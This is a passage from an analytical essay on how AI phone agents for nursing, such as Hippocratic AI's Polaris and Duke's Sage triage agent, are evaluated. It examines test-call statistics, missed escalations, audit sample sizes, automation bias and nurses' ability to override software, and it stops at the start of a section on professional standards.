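In *Polaris*, Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues (2024) recruited more than 1,100 registered nurses and 130 physicians to pose as patients. Each tester received a patient's background and a reason for the call, talked to the agent by phone and then filled in a survey. One question was whether the agent had given any incorrect medical advice and, if so, whether it might cause no harm, minor harm, severe harm or death. An error was therefore whatever the tester recognised as one. The company's clinical team reviewed the calls that testers flagged.

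For comparison, 60 of the nurses also took calls from human nurses, who had the same patient information and the same goals.

| Testers' answers | Human nurses | Polaris, rated by nurses | Polaris, rated by physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incorrect advice | 81.2% | 96.9% | 96.2% |
| Advice that might cause minor harm | 4.1% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Advice that might cause severe harm | 0% | 0.04% | 0.15% |
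| Caller listened | 94.5% | 89.8% | 89.6% |
| Caller got to know the patient as a person | 57.6% | 78.4% | 74.7% |
| Caller was as effective as a nurse | 87.3% | 85.7% | 86.7% |

The severe-harm figures probably amount to two calls out of about 3,475. The human nurses had none, but they called only 60 testers, so the study could not show which group was more likely to make a very serious mistake.

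The testers knew when they were talking to an AI, which could have made them more critical or more easily impressed. The company also excluded testers whose first conversations were shorter than about four minutes. That removes people who didn't take the job seriously, but it could also remove people who hung up because the agent handled the call badly.

Some of the human nurses' errors may have come from working from memory. In a separate test of how medicines affect laboratory results, nurses answered 63% of questions correctly, GPT-4 74% and Polaris 80%, but a nurse at work can look up these effects.

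### The 307,038 test calls

Hippocratic AI's next evaluation was almost a hundred times larger. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* reports that 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians tested four successive versions of the agent. They made 307,038 calls, or about 49 each. In the company's *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture*, the chief executive describes "hiring" these 6,234 clinicians.

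Grading had three tiers. The clinician on the call flagged anything that seemed unsafe, nurses on the company's staff decided whether the concern was valid and how serious it was, and physicians settled the difficult cases. The evaluation compared the product with its earlier versions, not with human nurses. The share of calls with correct advice rose from about 80% before Polaris to 96.79% for Polaris 1.0, 98.75% for 2.0 and 99.38% for 3.0.

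The later tiers reviewed concerns that a tester had already raised. They could remove false alarms but were not designed to find errors the tester had missed, so they were more likely to lower the measured error rate than to raise it. The Swiss study of telephone triage had the same weakness.

The company also uses the clinicians' labels from the test calls to train and calibrate the models that check the conversation, so mistakes that testers find in one version help train the next. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but a rising score on these calls is weaker evidence of how the system handles problems that no tester has thought to act out.

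In *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, Bhimani (2025), the company's chief medical officer, credits the evaluation with allowing more than 95% of patient calls to run on "auto-pilot".

The published figures have since changed. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same evaluation as 306,965 interactions with 6,527 clinicians, and gives the final version's score as 99.58%. These changes are small, but the figures for Polaris 1.0 changed more. Its share of correct advice is now 93.23%, and its rate of potentially severe harm is 0.32% instead of 0.06%. A further 0.06% of its calls contained advice that could have killed the patient. In the 2025 figures, severe errors became more common between versions 1.0 and 2.0, but in the 2026 figures they fell by about two-thirds.

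The two sets of figures may come from different batches of calls. The 2025 figure for severe harm fits the 2024 study, since 0.06% of 3,475 calls is two calls. Either way, a hospital's conclusion from the published trend would have depended on which paper it read.

### The 99.9% safety score

The 2026 paper reports that Polaris reached a clinical safety score of 99.9% and that patients have had more than 10 million real calls with it. It gives these results by version:

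| Verdict on the advice | Polaris 1.0 | Polaris 2.0 | Polaris 3.0 | Polaris 4.0 | Human clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 93.23% | 98.75% | 99.38% | 99.90% | 81.16% |
| Wrong but harmless | 4.55% | 1.02% | 0.55% | 0.10% | 14.72% |
| Could cause minor harm | 1.83% | 0.13% | 0.07% | 0% | 4.12% |
| Could cause severe harm | 0.32% | 0.10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Could cause death | 0.06% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

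Mukherjee and colleagues are less clear than the earlier studies about who graded the calls. They combine clinicians' test calls, automated raters and a retrospective review of transcripts, escalation logs and incident reports. The automated raters, which are language models trained on clinicians' labels, can score every call. They do not report how many live calls a clinician heard. Calls in one of the company's programmes lasted 3.3 minutes on average, and at that length 10 million calls would take 550,000 hours to play back, so software must have done most of any call-by-call grading.

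If the score applies to all 10 million calls, about 10,000 of them contained wrong advice, all of it classed as harmless. A grader reading a transcript can judge whether advice was likely to hurt someone, but cannot see what happened to the patient afterwards.

The table reuses the 2024 results for human nurses as its figures for human clinicians. It therefore compares role-played calls from 2024, graded by the nurses who took part in them, with a score that the paper attributes to live calls. Many live calls involve much less clinical judgment than the role-plays did. One programme phoned women whose mammograms were normal, and another booked appointments. *Polaris 4* (Mukherjee, 2025) nonetheless describes the system as safer than the average human clinician "for equivalent tasks". To support that claim, the company would need to give nurses and the agent the same calls, with the same graders.

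#### Escalation

Polaris escalated 3.4% of connected calls in June 2025 and 0.77% in August, either by transferring the patient immediately or by sending the call for human review within 24 hours. The company presents the fall as a reduction in unnecessary transfers. It may well be, but the rate would also fall if Polaris missed more sick patients.

The error rate for escalation was 0.07% of all calls, but most of those calls came from people who were never in danger, as with undertriage in emergency departments. Out of 10,000 calls, the agent would escalate 77 and make an escalation error on seven. If all 77 escalations were right and all seven errors were patients it should have escalated, then 84 patients needed a human and the agent missed 8% of them. The true figure could be lower if some of the seven errors were needless transfers, or higher if some of the 77 escalations were needless.

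The paper has better evidence that the specialist models help. The conversing model alone had an escalation error rate of 7.4%, about a hundred times that of the full system. The rate for GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, was 15%.

Hippocratic AI later tested escalation separately. *Benchmarking Polaris 5.0* describes a set of 3,400 call transcripts covering eight kinds of problem, including heart and breathing emergencies. Three registered nurses labelled each transcript independently, and a senior clinician settled cases where they disagreed too much. Polaris 5.0 was right 99.75% of the time (95% confidence interval 99.54% to 99.87%), which means it made eight or nine errors. This grading is more careful than a single tester's opinion, but the test can't show whether the agent would have got the patient to mention the symptom, because the patient in the transcript already has.

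Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 5.0* compares that 99.75% with 95.56% for Polaris 4.0. The benchmark page lists version 4.0 as the main model only, so the comparison seems to be between the complete 5.0 system and 4.0 without its specialist models. Much of the apparent improvement may come from that difference.

Many of the company's other benchmarks are small, with an average of about 160 samples per task. A model that gets all 160 right could still have a true error rate of nearly 2%.

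### How much harm could a clean test miss?

Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* cites more than 725,000 test calls and 200 million live patient interactions. Even if none of the test calls had contained a severely harmful error, the true rate of such errors could be above zero, because a rare error might not have come up.

Let *p* be the chance of severe harm on one call. The chance of *n* calls in a row without severe harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. After *n* calls without severe harm, the upper 95% limit on *p* is therefore about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

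For 725,000 calls, the limit is 3/725,000, or about 4 per million. At that rate, 200 million calls would include about 830 cases of severe harm. The test could not rule out a number that high, but the real number might be far lower or zero.

Testers found potentially severe errors in Polaris 1.0 and 2.0, so the most basic of the calculation's assumptions, that the pooled calls were free of severe harm, is false. A fair calculation would use only calls to the version in question. The company does not give that number for its 2025 evaluation, but the confidence interval around the final version's 99.58% implies roughly 64,000 calls.

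Hippocratic AI's *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare* now lists Polaris 6.0 and more than 775,000 test calls. The total was 725,000 when the company promoted version 5.0, so perhaps 50,000 of those calls tested the newest version.

| Test calls with no severe harm | Upper limit per million | Cases in 10 million calls | Cases in 200 million calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 725,000 (all versions, if none had erred) | 4 | 41 | 830 |
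| 64,000 (final version in the 2025 evaluation) | 47 | 470 | 9,400 |
| 50,000 (a guess for Polaris 6.0) | 60 | 600 | 12,000 |

Evidence about an older version still has some value, since much of the system carries over. But the company has gone from Polaris 3.0 to 6.0 since March 2025 and enlarged the main model, and any of those changes could have introduced a new fault.

The rule also assumes that graders notice every harmful error. If they notice only half, the limit doubles, from 4 per million to 8. Graders can easily miss an error of omission, such as a question about swollen ankles that the agent never asked, because nothing on the call sounds wrong.

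Test calls must also resemble live ones. A nurse who plays a heart-failure patient knows that sleeping in an armchair is a warning sign, and will probably mention it clearly enough for the agent to react. A real patient may not mention it. Many participants in the Oxford chatbot study left out important facts. Tests could also overstate the rate of severe harm, because testers may act out emergencies more often than patients have them.

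Finally, the rule counts every call as separate evidence. If a thousand testers act out the same case of chest pain, their calls provide a lot of evidence about that case and little about others.

#### Live calls as evidence

The company's website also reports 323 million patient interactions, "zero" incidents of harm and more than 31,000 patients appropriately escalated to nursing care. If each interaction were a conversation, the agent would have escalated about one patient in 10,000. But in August 2025 it was immediately transferring 26 in every 10,000 connected calls, and at that rate 31,000 transfers would correspond to about 12 million calls. Most "interactions" are therefore probably not full conversations. If so, fewer patients could have been harmed than the 323 million total suggests, but the safety record also covers fewer calls.

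A company may also count zero harms because nobody reported any. If an agent reassures a patient who is hospitalized four days later, the company will find out only if someone connects the admission to the call.

Sweden's national nurse line had 68 malpractice claims in 16 years, slightly less than one per million calls. A vendor would need about 3.5 million test calls without a severe error to put the upper limit on its agent's severe error rate that low. The comparison is biased in opposite directions because people call a nurse line when they feel ill and because most harm never leads to a claim.

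### Trials that follow the patient

Even perfect advice might not keep patients out of hospital. To find out whether the calls reduce admissions, researchers need to compare admission rates between patients who get the calls and similar patients who don't.

Calls from human nurses are a modest benchmark for AI agents. *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization* (Du, Anada and colleagues, 2026) found that patients whom nurses phoned after discharge made 28% fewer emergency department visits in the following week and 12% fewer over about a month. The calls did not significantly reduce readmissions. The trial was quasi-randomised, meaning that patients were assigned to groups by a method that was not truly random. An agent could match a nurse on every call and still not reduce readmissions, so a trial that measured only readmissions might wrongly suggest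 that the agent was useless.

Mixed results from automated text messages are a reason to be cautious about early good results. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Texting found more effective than phone calls for hospital discharge follow-ups* (2022) reported that a 30-day programme of automatic texts had reduced emergency visits and readmissions. But a study of a similar 30-day programme found no improvement in outcomes after discharge, according to mHealthIntelligence's *Text-based virtual care program did not improve post-discharge outcomes*. These programmes were simpler than an AI agent, but vendors also promise that agents will improve outcomes after discharge.

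Independent trials of voice agents have only recently begun. Trivedi and colleagues at the University of Sydney and Westmead Hospital randomised patients with atrial fibrillation, assigning four to AI calls for every one in the control group. Their main outcome was the change in a score specific to atrial fibrillation. This design suits a feasibility study, but the control group is small, and a trial would need far more patients to detect a difference in rare harms.

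*Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications* (Salini, Ajee and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for a randomised trial in patients recovering from heart bypass surgery. The trial covers readmission, among other topics, and has no results yet.

*From Days to Minutes* (2026) tested an agent that triages vital signs sent in from patients' homes. In a retrospective comparison, the agent detected deterioration more often than individual clinicians did, though the clinicians worked from prepared summaries. The researchers next plan to compare hospital admissions and deaths with those of past patients. They also suggest connecting the agent to one that phones patients, which they say would need separate validation.

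No published randomised trial seems to have shown that phone calls from a language-model agent reduce readmissions or deaths, or that they are as safe as the same calls from a nurse. Hippocratic AI advertises that its customers have had lower readmission rates, but cites no trial to support this.

#### What the company's own studies measured

Hippocratic AI's studies of live programmes mostly report whether patients took part and whether they liked the service. At WellSpan Health, a hospital group in Pennsylvania and Maryland, the agent offered coaching before a colonoscopy to 1,627 patients who had opted in, and 30.8% completed a full conversation. The 460 patients who gave a rating gave an average score of 8.65 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend the service. When the agent phoned 11,000 patients with normal mammogram results, 45.6% answered and 24.9% completed the conversation.

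The patients who did not finish their calls matter most for safety. A heart-failure patient may hang up because she is too breathless to talk, and she will not appear in the satisfaction score or in any measure of whether the agent's advice was correct. If an agent completes only a quarter of its calls, somebody else still has to reach the other three-quarters of patients, even if the agent's advice is right on 99.9% of the calls it completes.

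In another study, by Mukherjee and colleagues, 18.2% of Spanish speakers agreed to a colorectal cancer screening test after a call from the agent, compared with 7.1% of English speakers. They conclude that AI calls in a patient's own language can reduce disparities. This may be true, but the study can't show how much of the difference was due to the agent, because it called both groups and no group got ordinary outreach.

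### Benchmarks for nursing work

Academic benchmarks are more independent but less like a real call. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025) compares judging a model's clinical readiness by exam results to judging a driver by the written test alone. Researchers have therefore started building tests around conversations and everyday clinical tasks.

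*DischargeSim* (2025) is one of the tests closest to nursing. A "nurse agent" explains care after discharge to a simulated patient, and another language model grades the explanation. To check the grader, a nurse and a physician compared two agents' explanations in each of 49 cases. The grader agreed with the clinicians' preferences 79.6% of the time, nearly as often as the clinicians agreed with each other (85.7%).

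That makes the grader useful for choosing between two teaching styles. But the clinicians judged language, communication, coverage, teaching strategy and overall preference, none of which directly measures safety. A warm, clear and nearly complete explanation could still leave out how much weight a heart-failure patient can gain before they should call the clinic. Also, 49 cases are too few to show whether the grader would catch a rare dangerous statement.

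*DischargeBench* (2026) uses simulated patients with different personas to test AI discharge educators before hospitals deploy them. Simulation lets researchers repeat the same conversation thousands of times with one detail changed, which is impractical with human testers. But the simulated patients are language models, and may volunteer more information than a tired, elderly patient would.

In *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine*, Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar (2025) are optimistic about agents that phone patients, provided the agents are rigorously validated. The most useful measure would be the share of patients in danger whom an agent fails to escalate, as determined by someone other than the vendor. Overall accuracy on hundreds of thousands of mostly routine calls doesn't measure this share. The test need not be very large. If an independent group placed 300 calls,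 each with a different warning sign that the patient revealed only when asked, and the agent missed none, the rule of three would put its miss rate for such calls below about 1%.

### How a nurse shows that she is competent

A nurse graduates from an approved programme, passes the NCLEX, practises under supervision and then satisfies her employer that she can do each task, without having to make 300 test calls, let alone 725,000. The table sets these steps beside their closest equivalents for an agent.

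| Check on a nurse | What it can reveal | Closest test of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approved education | How she deals with many kinds of patient over several years | None |
| Licensing exam | Whether she can apply her knowledge to unfamiliar written cases | Benchmarks such as the 3,400 transcripts |
| Supervised practice | How she behaves with real patients while someone can step in | Clinicians' test calls, though the patients are acting |
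| Employer's competence check | Whether she can do this task in this hospital | The hospital's own test calls, if it makes any |

The checks on a human nurse provide very weak statistical evidence about her error rate. If a supervisor listens to ten of her calls and all ten go well, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is about 26%. The NCLEX is a better measurement because it adjusts the difficulty of its questions to her answers and can end once there is 95% confidence that her ability is above or below the passing standard. But it measures her ability on exam questions, not how often she will harm a patient.

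These checks are still useful because, as with exam results, good performance is stronger evidence of competence in a person than in a model. A nurse who handles ten varied calls well is unlikely to give the opposite advice on the eleventh because the patient said "puffy" instead of "swollen", but a language model might. An agent therefore needs much more testing than a nurse to justify the same confidence.

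That testing can also find problems that no check on a nurse would. Hippocratic AI tests Polaris on about 300 pairs of drug names that patients confuse, such as hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. No employer would test a new nurse on all of them. A vendor can run the same cases after every change and see at once if the agent has got worse at any of them. Nurses' skills also fade, but a hospital that checks them once a year may not notice for months.

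The checks on a nurse reveal things that the agent's tests don't. Her instructors watch her with frightened, confused and dishonest patients who aren't following a script. They see whether she asks for help when she doesn't know what to do, and whether she admits a mistake that nobody else noticed. They can also ask her to explain her decisions. An agent can give explanations too, but they may not describe how it reached its decisions.

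The employer's check is the easiest one for a hospital to copy and the easiest to skip. Local testing is necessary even when the vendor reports an impressive total, because the vendor's testers did not call from this hospital's catchment area, with its accents, or use its medication lists. They also did not find out what happens after a transfer. If an agent correctly recognises that a heart-failure patient needs a nurse but transfers her at six in the evening to a desk that closes at five, the vendor may record a correct escalation even though nobody answers her call.

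## What a nurse can supervise in practice

A nurse who supervises an aide gives directions at the start and inspects the work from time to time. If the aide makes 40 follow-up calls in a day and the nurse listens to two, she has heard 5% of them. An AI agent can hold a thousand conversations at once, and two calls would be 0.2% of those.

Initial direction carries over fairly well, because a nurse leader can write the questions and limits once and the agent will apply them to every patient. It is harder to keep the instructions a nurse gives an aide about a particular patient, such as a warning that his left ankle has been swollen for years because of an old clot. A discharge nurse could type these in, but at a minute per patient, 1,000 patients would take nearly 17 hours. That is manageable if many nurses share the work but unlikely to happen if nobody has set aside time for it.

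Inspection is more difficult. A hospital can organise it in three ways, which catch different errors.

| Form of supervision | What the nurse sees | Errors she can catch | Errors she will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each output | Every call, usually as a summary, before the decision takes effect | Wrong conclusions that are visible in the summary | Anything the agent misheard or left out of the summary |
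| Standing by for escalations | Only the calls that the agent transfers | Needless transfers, and bad advice given earlier in a transferred call | Every call that the agent should have transferred but didn't |
| Auditing samples | Some finished calls, in full | Errors of any kind that turn up in the sample | Most rare errors, and she finds the others after the call is over |

### Approving each output

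Of the three, only approval can stop an error on any call before it affects the patient. It works best when the nurse can check the original quickly. Duke University's endocrinology clinic receives hundreds of patient messages a week, and DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, has described using a language model to help sort them. A nurse who doubts how the model sorted a message can read the original in a few seconds.

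If an agent makes 1,000 six-minute phone calls, listening to all of them takes 100 hours, or more than 12 eight-hour nursing shifts. Nurses could make the calls themselves in the same time. One nurse could read a 30-second summary of each call in a little over eight hours, but the agent writes the summaries and may leave out important details. For example, a heart-failure patient might say that she slept well once she moved to the armchair, which can be a sign that her condition is worsening. If the summary reads only "slept well", the nurse will approve it because nothing on her screen indicates a problem.

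Nursing leaders interviewed in Penn LDI's *Penn Nursing Leaders Speak Out on AI's Growing Role in Patient Care* worried about this kind of wrong but highly convincing output. An AI-written summary of patient records saves a nurse no time if the nurse has to verify nearly all of it. Duke's innovation institute gives one of its lower grades to summaries that need "near-complete re-verification" before clinical use.

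### Standing by for escalations

Most vendors of phone agents offer the second arrangement, in which a nurse takes over when the agent escalates a call. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls a day and escalates 1% of them, a little above the rate Hippocratic AI reported for Polaris in August 2025. The nurse takes over 10 calls, and nobody checks the other 990.

Suppose also that 12 of the 1,000 patients needed a nurse. The agent transferred nine of them, along with one patient who did not need a nurse. To the nurse, the agent appears to be doing well, since nine of its ten transfers were right. The three patients it missed are among the 990 it did not transfer, and she would have seen the same ten transfers if it had missed 30.

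More generally, if the agent recognises a share *s* of the dangerous calls and the nurse handles a share *r* of those correctly, together they catch *s* × *r*. With *s* at 75% and *r* at 95%, they catch about 71%. A better nurse could raise this to 75% at most. A nurse on standby is therefore a good safeguard when the agent recognises that a call is dangerous, but cannot catch the calls it misses.

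An agent can fail to recognise a problem because the patient never mentions it or mentions it only vaguely. In the opinion column *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, Basu (2026) argues that current systems can be good at spotting a person at risk of a heart attack but fail the woman who says she is "just off". An experienced nurse would ask her what she means, but the phrase may not trigger any of the agent's rules, in which case no nurse gets the chance to ask.

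Patients sometimes signal trouble through their behavior. Wells and Park open their AI Now Institute report with a fictional night shift in which an older man throws a shoe at the screen of an "AI nurse" that is supposed to explain his discharge but cannot understand his accent. On a ward, somebody comes to see what happened, but when a patient at home hangs up, the software may record only a short call.

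Even correct escalations can overwhelm a nurse. Aides make calls at a human pace, so the patients they transfer reach her gradually. If the agent makes all 1,000 calls between nine and ten in the morning and each of the 10 transferred patients needs 15 minutes, she has two and a half hours of work to do in one hour, and she may have other patients too. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, says that a redesign of emergency triage should involve a triage nurse as well as an informatics specialist. The specialist can explain how an alert moves through the records system, and the nurse knows what happens when it arrives while she is assessing a patient.

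### The Duke triage line

On 3 December 2026, Hughes (2026) reported in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the North Carolina institute was extending its nurse triage line's voice agent to all eight of its locations. In a pilot, the agent had cut the share of calls routed directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds.

According to Yesil (2026), in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*, that share fell from 75% to 26%. The agent, Sage, made by Ellipsis Health, collects information from callers and filters out non-clinical requests. The projected saving is 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year, or about three and a half full-time jobs.

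This could well make patients safer. Before the pilot, a patient with a fever might have had to wait while nurses handled calls about appointments. An hour's delay matters because chemotherapy can leave people with few infection-fighting white blood cells, so even a low fever may be the first sign of a life-threatening infection.

However, these figures only measure call volume. Out of every 1,000 calls, about 490 that once went directly to a nurse no longer do. These calls may still reach a nurse later, with the caller's details already written down, or may never reach one. If one in 100 of those callers has a symptom that needs attention, about five patients depend on the agent to notice it. Some symptoms will be hard to notice, such as when a patient rings to move Thursday's appointment "because I've had the shivers since last night", which is both an administrative request and a report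 of a possible emergency.

Yesil, a doctor who researches health AI, does not say how often symptoms were missed in the pilot. He warns that fewer calls do not mean safer decisions, and he wants hospitals to track whether the agent escalates the right patients and what happens to them afterwards.

Duke's own standard is much the same. In Duke University's *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care*, the test for a tool that prioritises messages or drafts notes is "does it actually reduce workload without introducing errors?" A model that does well in a demonstration must also do well on Duke's own patient data and in its clinics. Duke Health has also described frameworks for assessing AI before deployment and monitoring it afterwards. The pilot's call figures show whether the agent reduces workload. To find out whether it introduces errors, Duke would need to follow up the callers whom the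 agent did not send to a nurse and count how many were in an emergency department within a few days.

The agent's job may also grow. Ellipsis Health has announced that it is adding triage protocols from another company, Clearstep, to Sage. A hospital that uses them would move from sorting requests to assessing symptoms, and a nurse who was comfortable standing by while the agent sorted requests might want to hear far more of the calls when it assesses symptoms. Reimagine Care, which also handles calls from cancer patients between visits, pairs AI-supported triage with nurses trained in oncology (Caffrey, 2026, *Reimagine Care Pitches a “Travel Desk” for Patients Between Cancer Visits*). The company treats recording and prioritising a symptom as only part of the work, because somebody then has to act on it.

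### How many calls an audit needs

Auditing is the only way to look inside the 990 calls without reviewing all of them. Its weakness is arithmetic. Suppose one call in 1,000 contains a serious error. As with the rule of three, a 95% chance of finding at least one such call means checking enough random calls, *n*, for 0.999^*n* to fall to 5%:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

At six minutes a call, one nurse would need about 300 hours, or seven and a half weeks of full-time work, to listen to those calls and might find only a single error. If a service like Duke's did this every month, the audits would take 3,600 hours a year, half of the projected saving.

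A more realistic audit might cover 10 calls a day, which takes an hour. After a month, the nurse would have heard 300 calls and would have a 26% chance of having heard an error. She would need 300 days to reach 95%. If the agent handles 1,000 calls a day, about 300 patients would have experienced the error by then.

Audits are even less useful for rescuing a particular patient. If exactly one of today's 1,000 calls went wrong, a nurse would have to check 950 of them today to have a 95% chance of finding it. Nurses can use audits to learn about the agent, which mostly benefits later patients.

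Organisations that use the same agent could share the work of checking its calls. Ellipsis Health's customers include UnitedHealth Group, Aetna and Highmark as well as Duke, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Ellipsis Health banks $45M for AI care manager*. If ten organisations running the same version each checked 300 calls and pooled the results, each would need only 30 hours. Pooling would reveal faults in the shared software but not those that arise at one hospital, such as a transfer line that nobody answers. Competitors would also have to tell one another about their errors.

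#### Targeted sampling

A hospital can find errors with far fewer checks by choosing which calls to review. It might pick calls with high-risk patients, those that ended abruptly, those from people who rang twice, and any that mention breathing or sleep. If these make up 10% of calls and contain 80% of the errors, the error rate among them is eight in 1,000 instead of one. The nurse then needs to check about 373 calls, which takes about 37 hours, for the same 95% chance of finding at least one error.

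The risk is that she will miss errors in the 90% of calls she no longer checks. Those calls contain the remaining 20% of errors, at a rate of about one in 4,500. She would have to listen to about 13,500 of them to have a 95% chance of finding an error. These errors are also likely to be the least familiar, because the hospital chose the target group using errors it already knew about. If nobody had realised that patients describe breathlessness as tiredness, nobody would have put "tired" on the list. A targeted audit therefore also needs a random sample, even though that sample will usually contain no errors.

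#### Automated review

A second AI model can read every transcript by the end of the day. Suppose it flags 80% of the calls with errors and 3% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 calls, it would flag about 31, which a nurse could listen to in three hours. Over ten days, she would find about eight of the ten errors, far more than a random audit would find in the same time.

Having a second model review the calls is probably the only affordable way to check every one, but it depends on two uncertain assumptions. The first is that the second model catches the first model's errors. Models often miss the same patients. In the South Korean study of triage conversations, three models all missed the same 36. A reviewer that reads only the transcript also cannot tell that the speech recognition dropped the word "not". The hospital can test this assumption only by having a nurse listen to some of the calls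 that the reviewer passed, which brings back the problem of sample size.

The other assumption is that the nurse stays alert. Thirty of the 31 flagged calls each day would be false alarms, and after a few weeks she may start to treat the real one as a false alarm too.

### Automation bias

All three forms of supervision depend on a nurse noticing an error when it is in front of her. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, suggest that she will often miss it.

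The most relevant study is *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025), by Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten real past cases and judged which patients were close to an emergency. Sometimes they had an AI prediction, an explanation of it, or both. They did roughly 50% to 60% better with the AI than without it when it was most accurate, but about 100% worse when it was most misleading, and the explanations did not prevent this. Nearly all the participants were students, and experienced nurses might be harder to mislead.

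Training in AI doesn't seem to be enough. In another 2025 experiment, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Half could see correct advice from ChatGPT, while the rest could see advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Because every doctor had AI advice, the experiment can't show how they would have done alone.

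An older and larger experiment included that comparison. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 American hospital clinicians, including nurse practitioners, on written cases with chest X-rays. The clinicians were 73% accurate unaided. A reasonably good AI model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. Showing them which part of the X-ray the biased model had relied on made little difference to their accuracy, even when that part was plainly irrelevant.

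In these experiments the AI was wrong often enough for an attentive person to become suspicious. But a nurse reviewing an agent that errs once in 1,000 calls would be right 99.9% of the time if she approved everything without looking. Even a diligent nurse could fall into this habit, because checking would come to seem like a waste of time.

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even without a machine's advice. Karla Evans and colleagues showed this in 2013 by adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. In daily practice, where cancer is rare, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. If a nurse auditing calls also missed 30% of the errors she heard, she would need to review about 4,280 calls instead of 2,995.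 A hospital could measure her miss rate by adding a few calls with known errors to her queue.

### When nurses disagree with the software

Noticing an error helps only if the nurse can correct it. When a phone agent makes an error on a call, she can usually call the patient back. Nurses' reports about other AI tools are less encouraging, though many come from critics of the technology.

In Wells and Park's composite story, a nurse is working a shift she had asked not to work. All week she could not find anyone on staff who could override the scheduling software. The November 2026 study behind the story compiled a list of AI tools from nurses' focus groups and from industry and news sources, refined it after a workshop, and then closely examined three tools, one each for scheduling, patient monitoring and charting. 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study,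 describes the interviewees as union nurses. They said scheduling software called Timpani gave a nurse six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff.

These methods are good for finding what can go wrong and how it feels to the nurse, but they can't show how common the problems are. The study's standpoint is also explicit, and it describes "AI" as a marketing term. Wells expressed a similar view at a union convention, where she urged health workers to scrutinise the AI in their workplaces, according to AFT's *Healthcare workers must be vigilant about how AI is used*.

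The best-known figures come from a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union. Where automated systems predicted patients' outcomes, complications or discharge needs, 40% of nurses said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgment (Advisory Board, 2024). Of all respondents, 60% did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. According to a commentary in American Nurse, the survey had 2,300 respondents, and 69% of those whose care AI heavily directs said it routinely contradicted what they knew to be right. The commentary also says that "most" could not override it, a stronger claim than the 40% figure supports.

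The union has a stake in the answers. Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* calls it one of the earliest and most forceful labour critics of AI in its members' workplaces, though the union accepts that AI could help them. Nurses with a grievance may also have been more likely to respond. But even if the true share were half as large, one nurse in five would be working with a score she could see was wrong but could not correct.

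A nurse may also not be able to challenge a score because she doesn't know what it means. In Michael Kennedy and Isobel Cockerell's *I'm a neurology ICU nurse*, Kennedy describes a system that rated how much care each patient needed "on a scale of one to infinity". Under the old ratings, nurses could point to a high score to argue that a patient needed his own nurse, but they could no longer do this with the new scores.

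Even where nurses are allowed to override an agent, workplace monitoring can discourage them from doing so. *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (The Markup, 2026) reports that call-centre nurses said AI and workplace monitoring put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals said their behaviour was being tracked. A nurse whose manager counts her minutes per call has a reason to accept the agent's summary and move on.

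Health systems report better results where nurses have the information, time and authority to disagree with the software. In Taylor and colleagues' study, the emergency triage tool seemed to make nurses' ratings more accurate, and the final rating was left to a nurse with the patient in front of her. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, rates that study's evidence as good. Goettl sees similar promise in sepsis warnings, because software can connect a pulse that rises from 87 to 125 over six hours with an old record of a wound infection.

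Kaiser Permanente went furthest in giving nurses time to review alerts. In Advance Alert Monitor, a programme at its Northern California hospitals, software scored patients on ordinary wards every hour. A separate team of nurses, who did not have to fit the work between other patients, reviewed the alerts remotely before contacting staff at the bedside. They could still act only on patients the software had flagged. Gabriel Escobar and colleagues studied the programme's staggered introduction at 19 hospitals and reported in 2020 that, among patients who reached the alert threshold, 15.8% died within 30 days where the programme was running, compared with 20.4% where it was not. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme.

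## Oversight requirements drawn from nursing standards

Kaiser Permanente chose to give a separate team of nurses time to review its alerts. No professional standard requires a hospital to do the same for an AI clinical agent, although nursing and hospital organizations issued plenty of advice on AI in 2025 and 2026.

### What professional bodies ask for

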